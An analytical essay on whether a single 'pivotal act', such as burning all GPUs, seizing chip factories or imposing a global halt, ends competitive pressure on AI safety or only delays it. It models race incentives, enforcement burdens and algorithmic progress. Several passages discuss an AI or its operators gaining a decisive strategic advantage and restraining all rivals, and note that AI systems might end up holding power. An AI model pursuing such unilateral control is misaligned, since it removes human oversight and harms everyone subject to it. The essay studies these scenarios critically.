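# Whether one decisive act ends competitive pressure on AI safety or only postpones it

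## Why rivals put pressure on AI safety, and what it would mean to end that

Competitive pressure on AI safety is the incentive to spend less on safety because a rival who spends less would get ahead. Companies face it, and so do the governments that back them. It matters most if future AI systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because the developer least willing to slow down is then also the most likely to build them first. Some proposals would make safe AI cheap and capable enough that nobody loses by choosing it. Others would have a company, state or coalition carry out a decisive act, which is a single intervention, by force, sabotage or agreement, meant to keep everyone else from building dangerous AI. The best-known version is the "pivotal act" described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Removing the rivals, at least for a while, would not necessarily end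 the pressure.

### Alignment and its cost

An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a narrower definition, under which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An aligned assistant in his sense can still misread an instruction, or buy apples for someone who prefers oranges. Alignment alone therefore doesn't make a system good at its job, and developers compete largely on how good their systems are.

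Alignment cost, which most of the literature calls the alignment tax, is the extra money or time an aligned system requires, or the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned one. markovial and Dakara, in the AI Alignment Forum's entry on the term, describe two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between.

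In *Aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky compares a hurried but responsible project with one that cuts every corner, where both have the same ideas and similar computing resources. He expects the responsible project to take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The extra time goes into building monitoring tools, testing for longer, approving changes more slowly, and avoiding quick solutions that nobody can inspect. His evidence is mostly analogy to space probes that no one can repair after launch, hospital equipment, and NASA software written almost without bugs at a hundred times the usual cost per line. These analogies are strong support for expecting some delay, but much weaker support for putting it at 50 percent rather than 10.

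### Two developers and one safety step

Suppose two developers, A and B, each need 12 months to build a very capable system. A safety step adds six months, in line with Yudkowsky's figure. Whoever finishes first wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing; if they tie, each has an even chance of winning. Skipping the safety step creates a 30 percent chance that the system causes a disaster, which leaves both developers with nothing, and taking the step removes that risk.

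| Choices | Expected result if the step takes six months | Expected result if the step takes no extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the step | 50 each | 50 each |
| A skips it, B takes it | A 70, B 0 | A 35, B 50 |
| Both skip it | 35 each | 35 each |

With the six-month delay, each developer does better by skipping the step, whatever the other does. A gets 70 instead of 50 if B takes the step, and 35 instead of 0 if B skips it. Both therefore skip it and do worse than if both had taken it, even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the 30 percent. Without the delay, taking the step is better for each of them in either case. Competitive alignment means having methods like this, which take little enough time and money, and are capable enough, that developers who use them do not fall behind those who don't.

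The example follows the logic of a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises that model as one in which each firm cuts safety to raise its chance of winning, which encourages its competitors to do the same. The paper adds that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. In the example, if losing the race safely were worth more than 40 to each developer, being careful would become the better response to a careful rival. Skipping would still be the better response to a rival who skips, so each developer's choice would depend heavily on what it believed about the other.

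People in a laboratory behave somewhat like this, though the evidence is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a repeated race in pairs. A Safe move advanced a player by one step and an Unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han expected higher risk to make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

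The best predictor of an Unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Being behind, the factor named in the paper's title, also mattered, but less reliably. In the regressions, race position had a significant effect only after the researchers added first-round choices, and then barely. Both findings come from exploratory analysis, not from tests of the preregistered hypotheses. Every participant had an opponent throughout, so the experiment cannot show how people behave once the rival is gone.

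### Why Christiano asks for competitive alignment

Christiano argues in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* that a developer acting alone cannot usefully adopt an alignment method that makes its systems less efficient, because the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Such a method therefore needs global coordination. Regulators might manage this within one country, with difficulty. Coordination between countries is harder, since a less prudent competitor may overtake a state that holds back its own industry.

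Christiano accepts that safety may take some extra resources today. He expects society to provide some, but the more safety requires, the harder the coordination problem becomes, and he thinks researchers should make that problem as easy as they can. His standard of success is that the share of resources spent on alignment shrinks towards zero as AI systems grow more powerful. He admits that this may be impossible. He keeps the strict standard partly because researchers can usually tell whether a method is competitive, but struggle to estimate how far an uncompetitive one will fall short, and so tend to be too optimistic about it.

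Many parties might have to coordinate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A count from 2020 is a poor guide to who can compete at the frontier now, but it suggests that an agreement among a few leading companies would leave many people out.

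*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that one careful developer achieves little alone. In its model, three labs each choose what share of their compute (chips and the power to run them) to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. When all three race, each spends half its compute on this research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one lab cuts its share to the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If the rule binds all three, the risk falls to 6 percent. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between these cases is more informative than the exact risk in each.

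Safety rules that do not limit speed do not remove the incentive either. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, volunteered to adopt safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan tests a much stronger measure that requires every lab to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent. The labs respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to about 54 percent.

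*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo 2020) distinguishes three ways an AI system can be competitive. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its competitors, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready no later, or not much later. Date matters most if the first system past some threshold improves so fast that its owner can dominate everyone else. A project that is twice as capable and half the price would then still lose if it arrived 100 days late. If the world economy instead changes gradually over decades, the date hardly matters, and cost and performance decide the outcome.

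### The proposed exception

*Alignment tax* gives Christiano's two responses to the tax, which are to pay it, through persuasion or coordination, or to reduce it. A decisive act by one party instead removes the competitors who kept that party from paying the tax, but doesn't reduce it. Without B in the example, A gets 100 with the safety step and 70 without it, so A waits the extra six months. The aligned system may still be slow and expensive.

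Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls a training method competitive if a team with a reasonable lead can use it without losing that lead. A developer seven months ahead can take a six-month safety step and still be ahead, so a lead eases the pressure even while rivals remain. Stopping the rivals lengthens the lead. Hubinger also counts a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to overpower all opposition, among the ways a safe system could reduce the wider risk.

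Gan's model makes the effect of removing rivals fairly exact. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative risk by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle. With N labs the hurdle is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which measures the ordinary loss from waiting. The middle term arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The last term is the incentive to win the prize, where κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the terms are 0.25, 0.5 and 7.5 percent a month. With only one lab (N = 1), the last two terms are zero. A sole developer in this model follows the same schedule as three labs under a common rule, taking 69 months to complete a stretch of development that racing labs cover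 in 18.

That is the most favourable case for a decisive act, but the model has a fixed number of labs, so none enter the race later. Even under the exception, the safe system, or whatever else carries out the act, must be ready before a rival finishes and strong enough to stop that rival. Some competition over how soon systems are ready and how well they perform therefore remains until the act.

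### Four results and a test

Stopping rivals can have four results. It ends the pressure if no developer gains by cutting safety any more, even without enforcement. It delays the pressure if rivals later return and the incentive to cut safety returns with them. It turns the pressure into an enforcement burden if the rivals stay stopped only because someone keeps monitoring, restricting and responding. It moves the pressure elsewhere if the original rivals drop out but others start competing in the same way, such as factions within the group that stopped them.

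Competitive pressure has ended if it would not return even if the actor did nothing further. If it would return, the result depends on what the actor does next. An actor that stops intervening has only delayed the pressure. One that keeps intervening to hold it off has taken on an enforcement burden, which amounts to a delay that somebody keeps renewing. The test has to cover everyone who could race, including the actor and its allies, or it will miss pressure that has moved from some competitors to others.

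The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar division in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*. He argues that a world that avoids superintelligent AI agents will fail unless it either prevents them for ever or at some point moves on to handling them. On that view, the value of a delay depends on what people do with it.

In the example of A and B, suppose A destroys all advanced AI chips but its own in a single night and then does nothing more. The factories and the knowledge survive, so B can rebuild. If B needs 24 months to replace its chips and 12 to build its system, it finishes in month 36 instead of month 12, while A finishes in month 18 with the safety step included. The act therefore delays B by 24 months, and the pressure on A eases but returns as B rebuilds. A safe system does nothing to B while it sits in A's data centre, so A needs time beyond month 18, and by month 36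 it must have reached a state in which B no longer matters. If B had replaced its chips in three months, it would have finished in month 15, and A would not have had time for even one safety step before B finished.

If A also seizes the chip factories and posts guards, B stays stopped only as long as the guards stay, so A must keep enforcing the halt. Enforcement may become harder if better methods let B reach the same capability with fewer chips, because A must then search for smaller stocks. If A shares guard duty with an ally, each has access to the factories and reason to wonder whether the other is diverting chips to its own project, which creates competitive pressure between them.

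It is harder to tell whether a safe system that makes rivals harmless ends the pressure or only postpones it. If A's system repairs the weaknesses through which an unsafe AI could do damage or seize power, the repairs last without upkeep, and B no longer gains anything by cutting corners, then the pressure has ended and A can switch its system off. If the system must instead keep watching B and improve whenever B improves, the pressure is only held off and returns when the system stops. In a third case, B's system can no longer cause a disaster, but cutting corners still makes it cheaper to run and lets it take A's customers. The pressure then continues, because A still has a reason to spend less on safety.

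## The case that one decisive act buys enough time

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Until late 2021, the term also covered disasters on that scale. In practice, people usually use it more narrowly, for an act that ends the "acute risk period". During this period, any of several developers could destroy the world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as broadly capable as a person.

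### The definition and the deck of cards

Yudkowsky calls the definition guarded because he expects people to stretch it unless they make an effort not to. They are tempted to stretch it when their project turns out to matter less than they hoped. For example, a funder who fears an AI catastrophe might offer grants for AI safety, and a researcher might apply who would rather write about driverless trucks. The researcher can argue that trucks will put drivers out of work, that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an arms race harder to avoid. Every step could be true, but truck drivers' jobs are one small influence among many, and the race would go on much as before. Yudkowsky wants to reserve the term for acts that change the situation by themselves.

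He compares AI development to dealing from a deck that contains a few aces, each standing for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Red aces turn out well and black ones end in catastrophe. The dealing continues until an ace or a card that stops the game comes up. A joker that permanently kept aces from coming up would be hugely important, though not necessarily good. A card that raises the share of red among the remaining aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is very welcome but not pivotal. A card that slows the dealer by 1 percent isn't pivotal either.

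A delay, however long, does not by itself make AI development less dangerous. A ten-year halt helps only if people use the time to reduce the dangers, or if the halt becomes permanent.

Yudkowsky's example of an act that changes the competition without ending it is uploading, a hypothetical technology that scans a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. In the example, a limited AI that can design molecular machines but cannot model human minds in much detail builds the scanner. The AI's operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so thirty years of thinking takes about 26 hours. The uploads, which would not exist without the AI, might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have decades or centuries to do and check their work while everyone else had days. The real gain would be smaller, since training a large model to test an idea would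 take as long as it does now.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. He uses it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, but says there that he does not advocate it. Tiny machines that hunted down every GPU on Earth would have to work in an open and very complicated environment, which would make an AI that ran them needlessly hard to align. He also thought every real candidate for a pivotal act was too far outside acceptable politics to discuss, so he picked one he could disown.

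The example is meant to show how much power an AI would need to keep anyone else from destroying the world six months or three years later, and he calls it a "mild overestimate." If it were not an overestimate, he adds, it would be the smallest act that works and therefore the right one, and he could no longer disown it.

He uses it mainly to test alignment proposals. Many methods might produce an AI that is safe because it is weak. He points out that a sponge is also safe, but it wouldn't stop Facebook AI Research, his stock example of a careless rival, from catching up six months later. A chatbot that improves public debate wouldn't stop it either. He concludes that no act is weak enough for a harmless AI to perform, strong enough to stop all other developers, and still beyond what people can do without AI. His reasons are that nobody has named such an act and that he sees no reason for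 one to exist. That is a fair presumption but not a proof, and he was writing about the AI and politics of 2022.

### The argument in four premises

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky cofounded, gave a fuller version of the reasoning in an appeal for donations. MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that nobody can yet say much about what that future looks like, and that people who settled on one in a hurry would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a stable period in which to develop better judgement and solve alignment fully. Before that period can start, somebody has to use a powerful new technology to end the acute risk period, and MIRI expected AGI to be the first technology capable of this. In its scenario, a careful project that held a technical lead would build an aligned AGI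 with only the capabilities needed for the job, then use it on a small set of science and engineering tasks. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that this was the course of events MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, not a plan for MIRI to build AGI.

Combined with *AGI Ruin*, this gives an argument with four premises:

1. Unless someone prevents it, some developer will eventually build an unsafe AI that can cause a catastrophe.
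2. A limited AI that can stop the other developers is easier to align than a fully general one, so a careful developer can have it ready in time.
3. The time bought by stopping them is at least the time needed to reach a state in which they no longer matter.
4. After that, a safe AI system or wiser institutions take over.

If all four are true, one act is enough, even though the delay it causes is temporary.

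Yudkowsky argues that an unsafe developer will turn up because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. *AGI Ruin* predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and that the number will grow as weaker and weaker actors gain the ability. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide. Yudkowsky doesn't show how he arrived at two years or five actors, so I would not rely on those figures, but the trend is plausible. It also counts against any decisive act that destroys only chips, since the published methods would survive.

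The evidence that a limited AI is easier to align is mostly conceptual. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, compares a task AI, which carries out orders of limited scope, with a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals by itself. A task AI can check with its users before and during a job, and it needs only enough power to do that job. Its developers have to describe how to do one thing safely, which may be simpler than describing everything that people value. The entry claims only a modest gain, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

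Christiano disagrees in the comments under the entry. He argues that an AI that needs a person's instructions for every medium- or long-term decision would be at an enormous disadvantage to one that predicts what its users would say, and only slightly safer. Yudkowsky replies that he sees no computational disadvantage and that the sovereign is probably a lot harder to build safely. But he allows that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its developers specify, in which case limiting the AI would make the task almost no easier.

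If Christiano is right that alignment puts a developer at a large disadvantage, the careful developer has to accept that disadvantage while its rivals are still racing.

### Time bought and time needed

Let B be the time bought, measured from the act to the day when a rival could finish a dangerous AI. Let N be the time needed, measured from the act to the day when rivals no longer matter. The condition is

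B ≥ N

Suppose the act delays every rival by ten years. If alignment takes five years, the delay is long enough, and it doesn't matter that rivals could return in year ten. If alignment takes thirty years, the same act lets rivals return twenty years too early.

The act's effects only have to last until something better is ready. MIRI always meant its stable period to lead to something else, and an early list of pivotal events included preventing all hostile superintelligences, ideally only temporarily.

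Uncertainty about N, the number of years needed, makes a fixed delay less attractive than it first looks. If N is equally likely to be five or thirty, the average is 17.5, but an act that buys 20 years is enough only half the time, as often as one that buys ten. The delay would have to last thirty years to be enough in both cases.

One way to close a gap of twenty years is for the researchers to work three times as fast, which brings thirty years down to ten. The uploads help in this way, by reducing N without changing B. The actor could also repeat the act. Three acts that each buy ten years cover thirty. But if rivals adapt, so that each act buys only 70 percent as long as the last, the actor needs seven acts. If each buys only 60 percent as long, the total stays below 25 years however many times the actor repeats the act. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show how much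 the argument depends on the act remaining effective when repeated.

### Who keeps rivals stopped in the meantime

If the act only destroys chips or factories, the actor doesn't have to guard anything while rivals rebuild. But the time the act buys (B) then depends only on how fast they rebuild, and the actor cannot extend it if alignment turns out to be harder than expected.

Proponents have mostly imagined acts whose effects can last as long as necessary. Yudkowsky counts releasing a swarm of tiny machines as pivotal if it melts the world's GPU farms and then prevents anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. This would suspend AGI development until someone chose to lift the ban. Another such act would be to order an AI to give its users the power to shut down unsafe projects for the foreseeable future, with as little disruption as possible.

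Both versions require continued enforcement. If the swarm stopped working, the race would resume. Rivals could study how it distinguishes forbidden processors from permitted ones, then design an AI chip that passes as permitted. Ordinary processors can also do some of the same work. The usual reply is that whoever controls such a swarm could take further action to keep the world as it is. That is probably right, but the plan would then be a series of acts with no obvious end, carried out against people who learn from each one. Yudkowsky counts keeping things from "falling over immediately afterwards" as part of the difficulty of any pivotal act.

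Proponents must therefore either hope that N is shorter than a fixed delay or enforce the act for as long as N turns out to be. The uploads avoid this problem but depend on technology that nobody has. They would give a developer with an ordinary six-month lead 5,000 years of thinking time without the need to stop anyone else.

### What takes over afterwards

The length of N also depends on what has to be ready at the end, because "solving alignment" can mean at least two things. Suppose that after some years the careful developer has a reliable method, but it makes a system 30 percent more expensive to run. Returning rivals can still skip the method and charge less, so the safe system has to keep monitoring them and take over enforcement. If the method instead adds almost nothing to the cost, the developer can publish it and stop restraining rivals, though someone who wants to cause harm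 could still misuse AI.

The reliable method could plausibly take five years to develop and the cheap one thirty. A ten-year delay would then be long enough to build a safe system, but that system would have to keep guarding against unsafe ones. The argument would succeed as written, because a safe system would have taken over, without ending the competitive pressure. Proponents who say that alignment needs only a few more years should specify which method they mean.

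Wiser institutions raise the same difficulty, because they might still need enforcement to prevent a race. A world government may be wiser than whoever burned the GPUs, but if it needs inspectors in every data centre, someone would still race without them. MIRI hoped that decision-makers would use the stable period to improve their judgement and reasoning. If better judgement reached every developer, including those who entered the field after the act, they might all refuse to race and enforcement could end. The 2017 appeal doesn't explain how it would reach them all, or what would keep the period stable.

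### Whether a short delay counts as pivotal

People who use the term "pivotal act" disagree about whether it covers an act that only delays AGI for a limited time. Some call any act pivotal if it delays AGI by a few years or decades. A common version is to delay AGI by ten years and use that time to solve alignment, on the theory that the problem will be much easier once people know what AGI looks like. Others count a delay only if it comes with a way to secure a lasting good outcome before it ends, or if the actor can extend it for as long as necessary. They prefer delays that can be extended, because plans to do something entirely new within a set number of years often fail.

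Destroying every chip factory on Earth is a useful test case. Someone who expects a catastrophe in six months to two years would gain ten years to solve alignment, 5 to 20 times as long as they would otherwise have had. Those who refuse to call the act pivotal argue that a generation later, either the factories will be back or algorithms will have improved so much that the old server farms can run AGI, and everyone will be in the same position again. After Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act changed in 2021, at least one participant classed this one as borderline.

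Much of this is a disagreement about N. An act that buys ten years is pivotal in the strict sense if alignment takes five years but not if it takes thirty, and nobody can know which on the day of the act. In the strict sense, then, only an act that succeeds counts as pivotal. This makes "A pivotal act ends the competitive pressure" true more or less by definition, since an act was never pivotal if the pressure came back with catastrophic results. The definition doesn't settle whether burning GPUs, sabotaging a rival or signing a treaty would end the pressure. Finding out requires comparing B with N for the specific act.

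The strict definition is still useful against people who present any delay as a solution. But under it, if ten years are needed, nine years count for no more than nine days. Critics of the whole concept object that it puts an artificial break in a continuous range of actions. They compare AI safety with the safety of a nuclear power plant, which comes mostly from many layers of protection and little from heroic interventions. Defenders reply that many helpful-sounding measures do not add up to an exit from the acute risk period, and that a general rule about complex systems can't rule out AGI being an exception. The critics have the stronger argument about delays. Two measures that each add five years can together add as much time as one that adds ten, so it makes little sense to dismiss both because neither is enough alone.

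### Where the proponents stand in 2025 and 2026

MIRI, which did most to develop the idea of one decisive act, now campaigns for an international agreement instead. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* made it a priority to raise the chance of such an agreement among major governments, and ranked policy and communications above research. *The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares also published a book on the danger that year. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky would count the book as a success only if it helped to bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. By June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* described its work since the "strategy pivot in 2024" as informing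 policymakers and the public about the risks and the need for a global halt.

MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research, from April 2026, explains why MIRI prefers a halt to a race for a decisive advantage. It considers a US project to build superintelligence first and use it to control AI development everywhere else, which is close to a pivotal act by a state. MIRI rejects this as too dangerous. Other powers might respond with sabotage or war, and the project would have to build superintelligent systems before anyone understood how to steer them. Even if the United States won, the result would be unstable, because the AI systems would eventually hold the power themselves. MIRI has in effect given up on the premise that a careful developer can align a sufficiently powerful AI in time.

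MIRI still argues that the halt would give researchers enough time to understand AI systems and solve the safety problems. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is meant to hold until developers can build superintelligence safely. B is therefore open-ended, and MIRI accepts that such a long halt has to be global and enforceable. It also proposes restricting the publication of better algorithms, in line with Yudkowsky's earlier point that restraint only postpones the deadline while software keeps improving.

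Force is still among the proposed responses. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares compared the right response to a superintelligence project with American strikes on Iranian uranium enrichment sites. He could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of building a superintelligence. He also said that with unlimited money he would buy the chip supply chain and refuse to sell any more chips. States would carry out the air strikes with ordinary weapons, and would have to be ready to strike again whenever another project appeared.

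Other recent plans would end the delay differently. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, under which companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Nobody would have to stop permanently, but the slowdown would have to hold until the work is done.

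Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, prefers a global pause lasting decades if the world can get one (*Against SURA*, 2026). He had earlier suggested that a well-meaning developer that happened to be able to stop all rivals should perhaps do so. He would use the pause for research on alignment or on making people more intelligent, or to "fortify" it so that it could last indefinitely. The first two uses aim to reach N before the pause ends, while fortifying it makes the enforcement permanent.

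If no global pause comes, Alexander's fallback is for the safety-minded companies in the lead to pause together for as long as their lead lasts and use that time for alignment research with the help of very advanced AI. He mentions leads of six months and two months. The AI would have to make the research ten times as fast to fit five years of alignment work into six months, and thirty times as fast to fit it into two. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but recommends preparing for it because he finds it hard to think of a better one if the race continues.

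## How a prevented AI system becomes possible again

An AI system prevented by a decisive act can become possible again in several ways. Rivals can replace the chips they lost. Hardware can get cheaper, so the same budget buys more compute. Better algorithms can reduce the compute the system needs. Methods and finished models can spread from the leading developers to others, and people who had no AI project at the time of the act can start one. Progress in one of these areas usually reduces the time the others take, so anyone who estimates them separately will overestimate the delay.

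### Destroying chips and stopping new ones

If an act destroys every chip in the world's data centres, factories will keep making new ones unless the act also closes or controls those factories. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of companies supply the memory and the lithography machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so a rival cannot easily bypass those factories.

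Chips already sold are harder to deal with. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, but smugglers leave no records, governments may keep chips at military sites, and a state that expects a ban has reason to stockpile. Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, even if most chips are easy to find. If the world had ten million AI chips and an actor destroyed 99 percent of them, the remaining 100,000 would still be enough for a very large training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out such a run together.

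If the act destroys the factories too, the delay depends on how fast rivals can rebuild them. Rebuilding a process that engineers already understand should take less time than inventing one, while those engineers are still around. But nobody has had to replace the whole industry at once, so any figure for this delay is a guess.

### How the compute requirement falls

Suppose a system needs C(0) chips today, and better algorithms divide that number by a every year. After t years it needs

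C(t) = C(0) / a^t

Suppose a system needs 100,000 chips today and that number is divided by a each year. If a is 3, the system will need about 1.7 chips after ten years. If a is 60, it will need less than one chip after three years. If a is only 1.3, it will still need about 7,250 chips after ten years.

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Published estimates of 3 to 60 apply to a field with more chips every year and few limits on research, and a halt would lower the rate. The formula also assumes a training run of fixed length, but a rival willing to train ten times as long needs roughly a tenth as many chips.

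The formula lets us compare acts that differ in what they leave rivals with. The table shows how many years pass before rivals can build the 100,000-chip system, excluding training time.

| What the act leaves | No algorithmic progress | a = 1.3 | a = 3 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chips, but factories that supply 10,000 a year | 10 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 hidden chips and no new ones | Never | 17.6 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
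| 100 hidden chips and no new ones | Never | 26.3 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

Whether the act stops chip production matters much more when algorithms improve slowly. The difference in delay between leaving the factories running and leaving 1,000 hidden chips is almost 14 years at a = 1.3, but about five months at a = 60. A more thorough search for hidden chips also adds a limited delay. Finding nine out of every ten adds 8.8 years at a = 1.3 but only 2.1 years at a = 3, and finding nine-tenths of the remainder adds the same again. The value of an attack on hardware therefore depends mostly on how fast algorithms would improve after it.

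### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually estimate *a* by finding models that reach the same score at different dates and comparing their training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 a year. Its own best guess is about 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The data are thin because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy after a few years. Fitting a line through a handful of models has produced results as absurd as 30,000 a year. Nearly all the estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the later stages of training that, among other things, teach models to reason before they answer.

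Other sources give different estimates of how much the computing needed falls each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts the reduction at a factor of 2 to 6. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6 with data and model size held constant. At that rate, the 100,000-chip system would still need about 900 chips after ten years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a median of 16 from one analysis and expects about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. One commenter on the full post found such figures reasonable for the fall in the cost of achieving benchmark scores, but thought they overstated algorithmic progress.

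MIRI's estimate is also a poor guide to a prevented system for a more basic reason. It measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. If a decisive act works, nobody has reached the prevented system's level, so the returning rival has to be the first to do so.

Once a stronger model exists, other developers can train their own models on its output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Developers cannot distill from a system that nobody has built. Epoch AI suspects that better data in general, including text that other models write, accounts for more of the measured progress than better algorithms do. During a halt, developers could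 still make some of these improvements to data with existing models.

Growing compute may explain another large part. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and data. Epoch AI reports that, in the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total gain is more than 20,000-fold.

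If that is right, a single value of *a* is misleading. Rivals with few chips would benefit much less from the same discoveries, and a halt that stopped training runs from growing would also stop much of the measured progress. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the results beyond that are extrapolated. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, so larger scale alone cannot explain the improvement.

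### Whether fewer chips mean fewer discoveries

Researchers test new algorithms on chips, so an act that removed the chips might slow progress in algorithms too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries needed. It covers 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training, that were used in Meta's Llama 3, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total number of computing operations in the experiments and the capacity of the hardware that ran them. The estimate for the Transformer includes every model that its inventors trained for the paper, all on one machine with eight chips.

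Barnett then counted how many of these innovations would have stayed within various limits. A cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have blocked only about half, as would a cap of eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, mostly because they are faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these still need many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads training over many chips, used negligible computation but hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

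Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the caps might have blocked more than it suggests. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas that need less compute. The count also omits post-training, where discoveries may need less compute, and anything companies kept to themselves, which could have needed more or less. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computation, the number of operations required rose 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, so a cap that would have allowed half of past discoveries might block more of the future ones.

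A bigger weakness is that the count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The Transformer is a partial exception, because its inventors used about 1 percent of the capacity of eight H100s. Neither a strict cap nor the loss of most chips would have kept them from trying it. But its advantage over older designs is small at that scale, and researchers who could never train anything larger might not have noticed how important it was. An act that removes most hardware would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress a good deal without stopping it. For a rival in hiding, the table's 1.3 column is likely to be more realistic than its 60 column.

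### AI that does AI research

This could change as AI systems take over more of the research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports on an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. During those weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The theory of competitive pressure would predict his company's pace, whatever he would have preferred.

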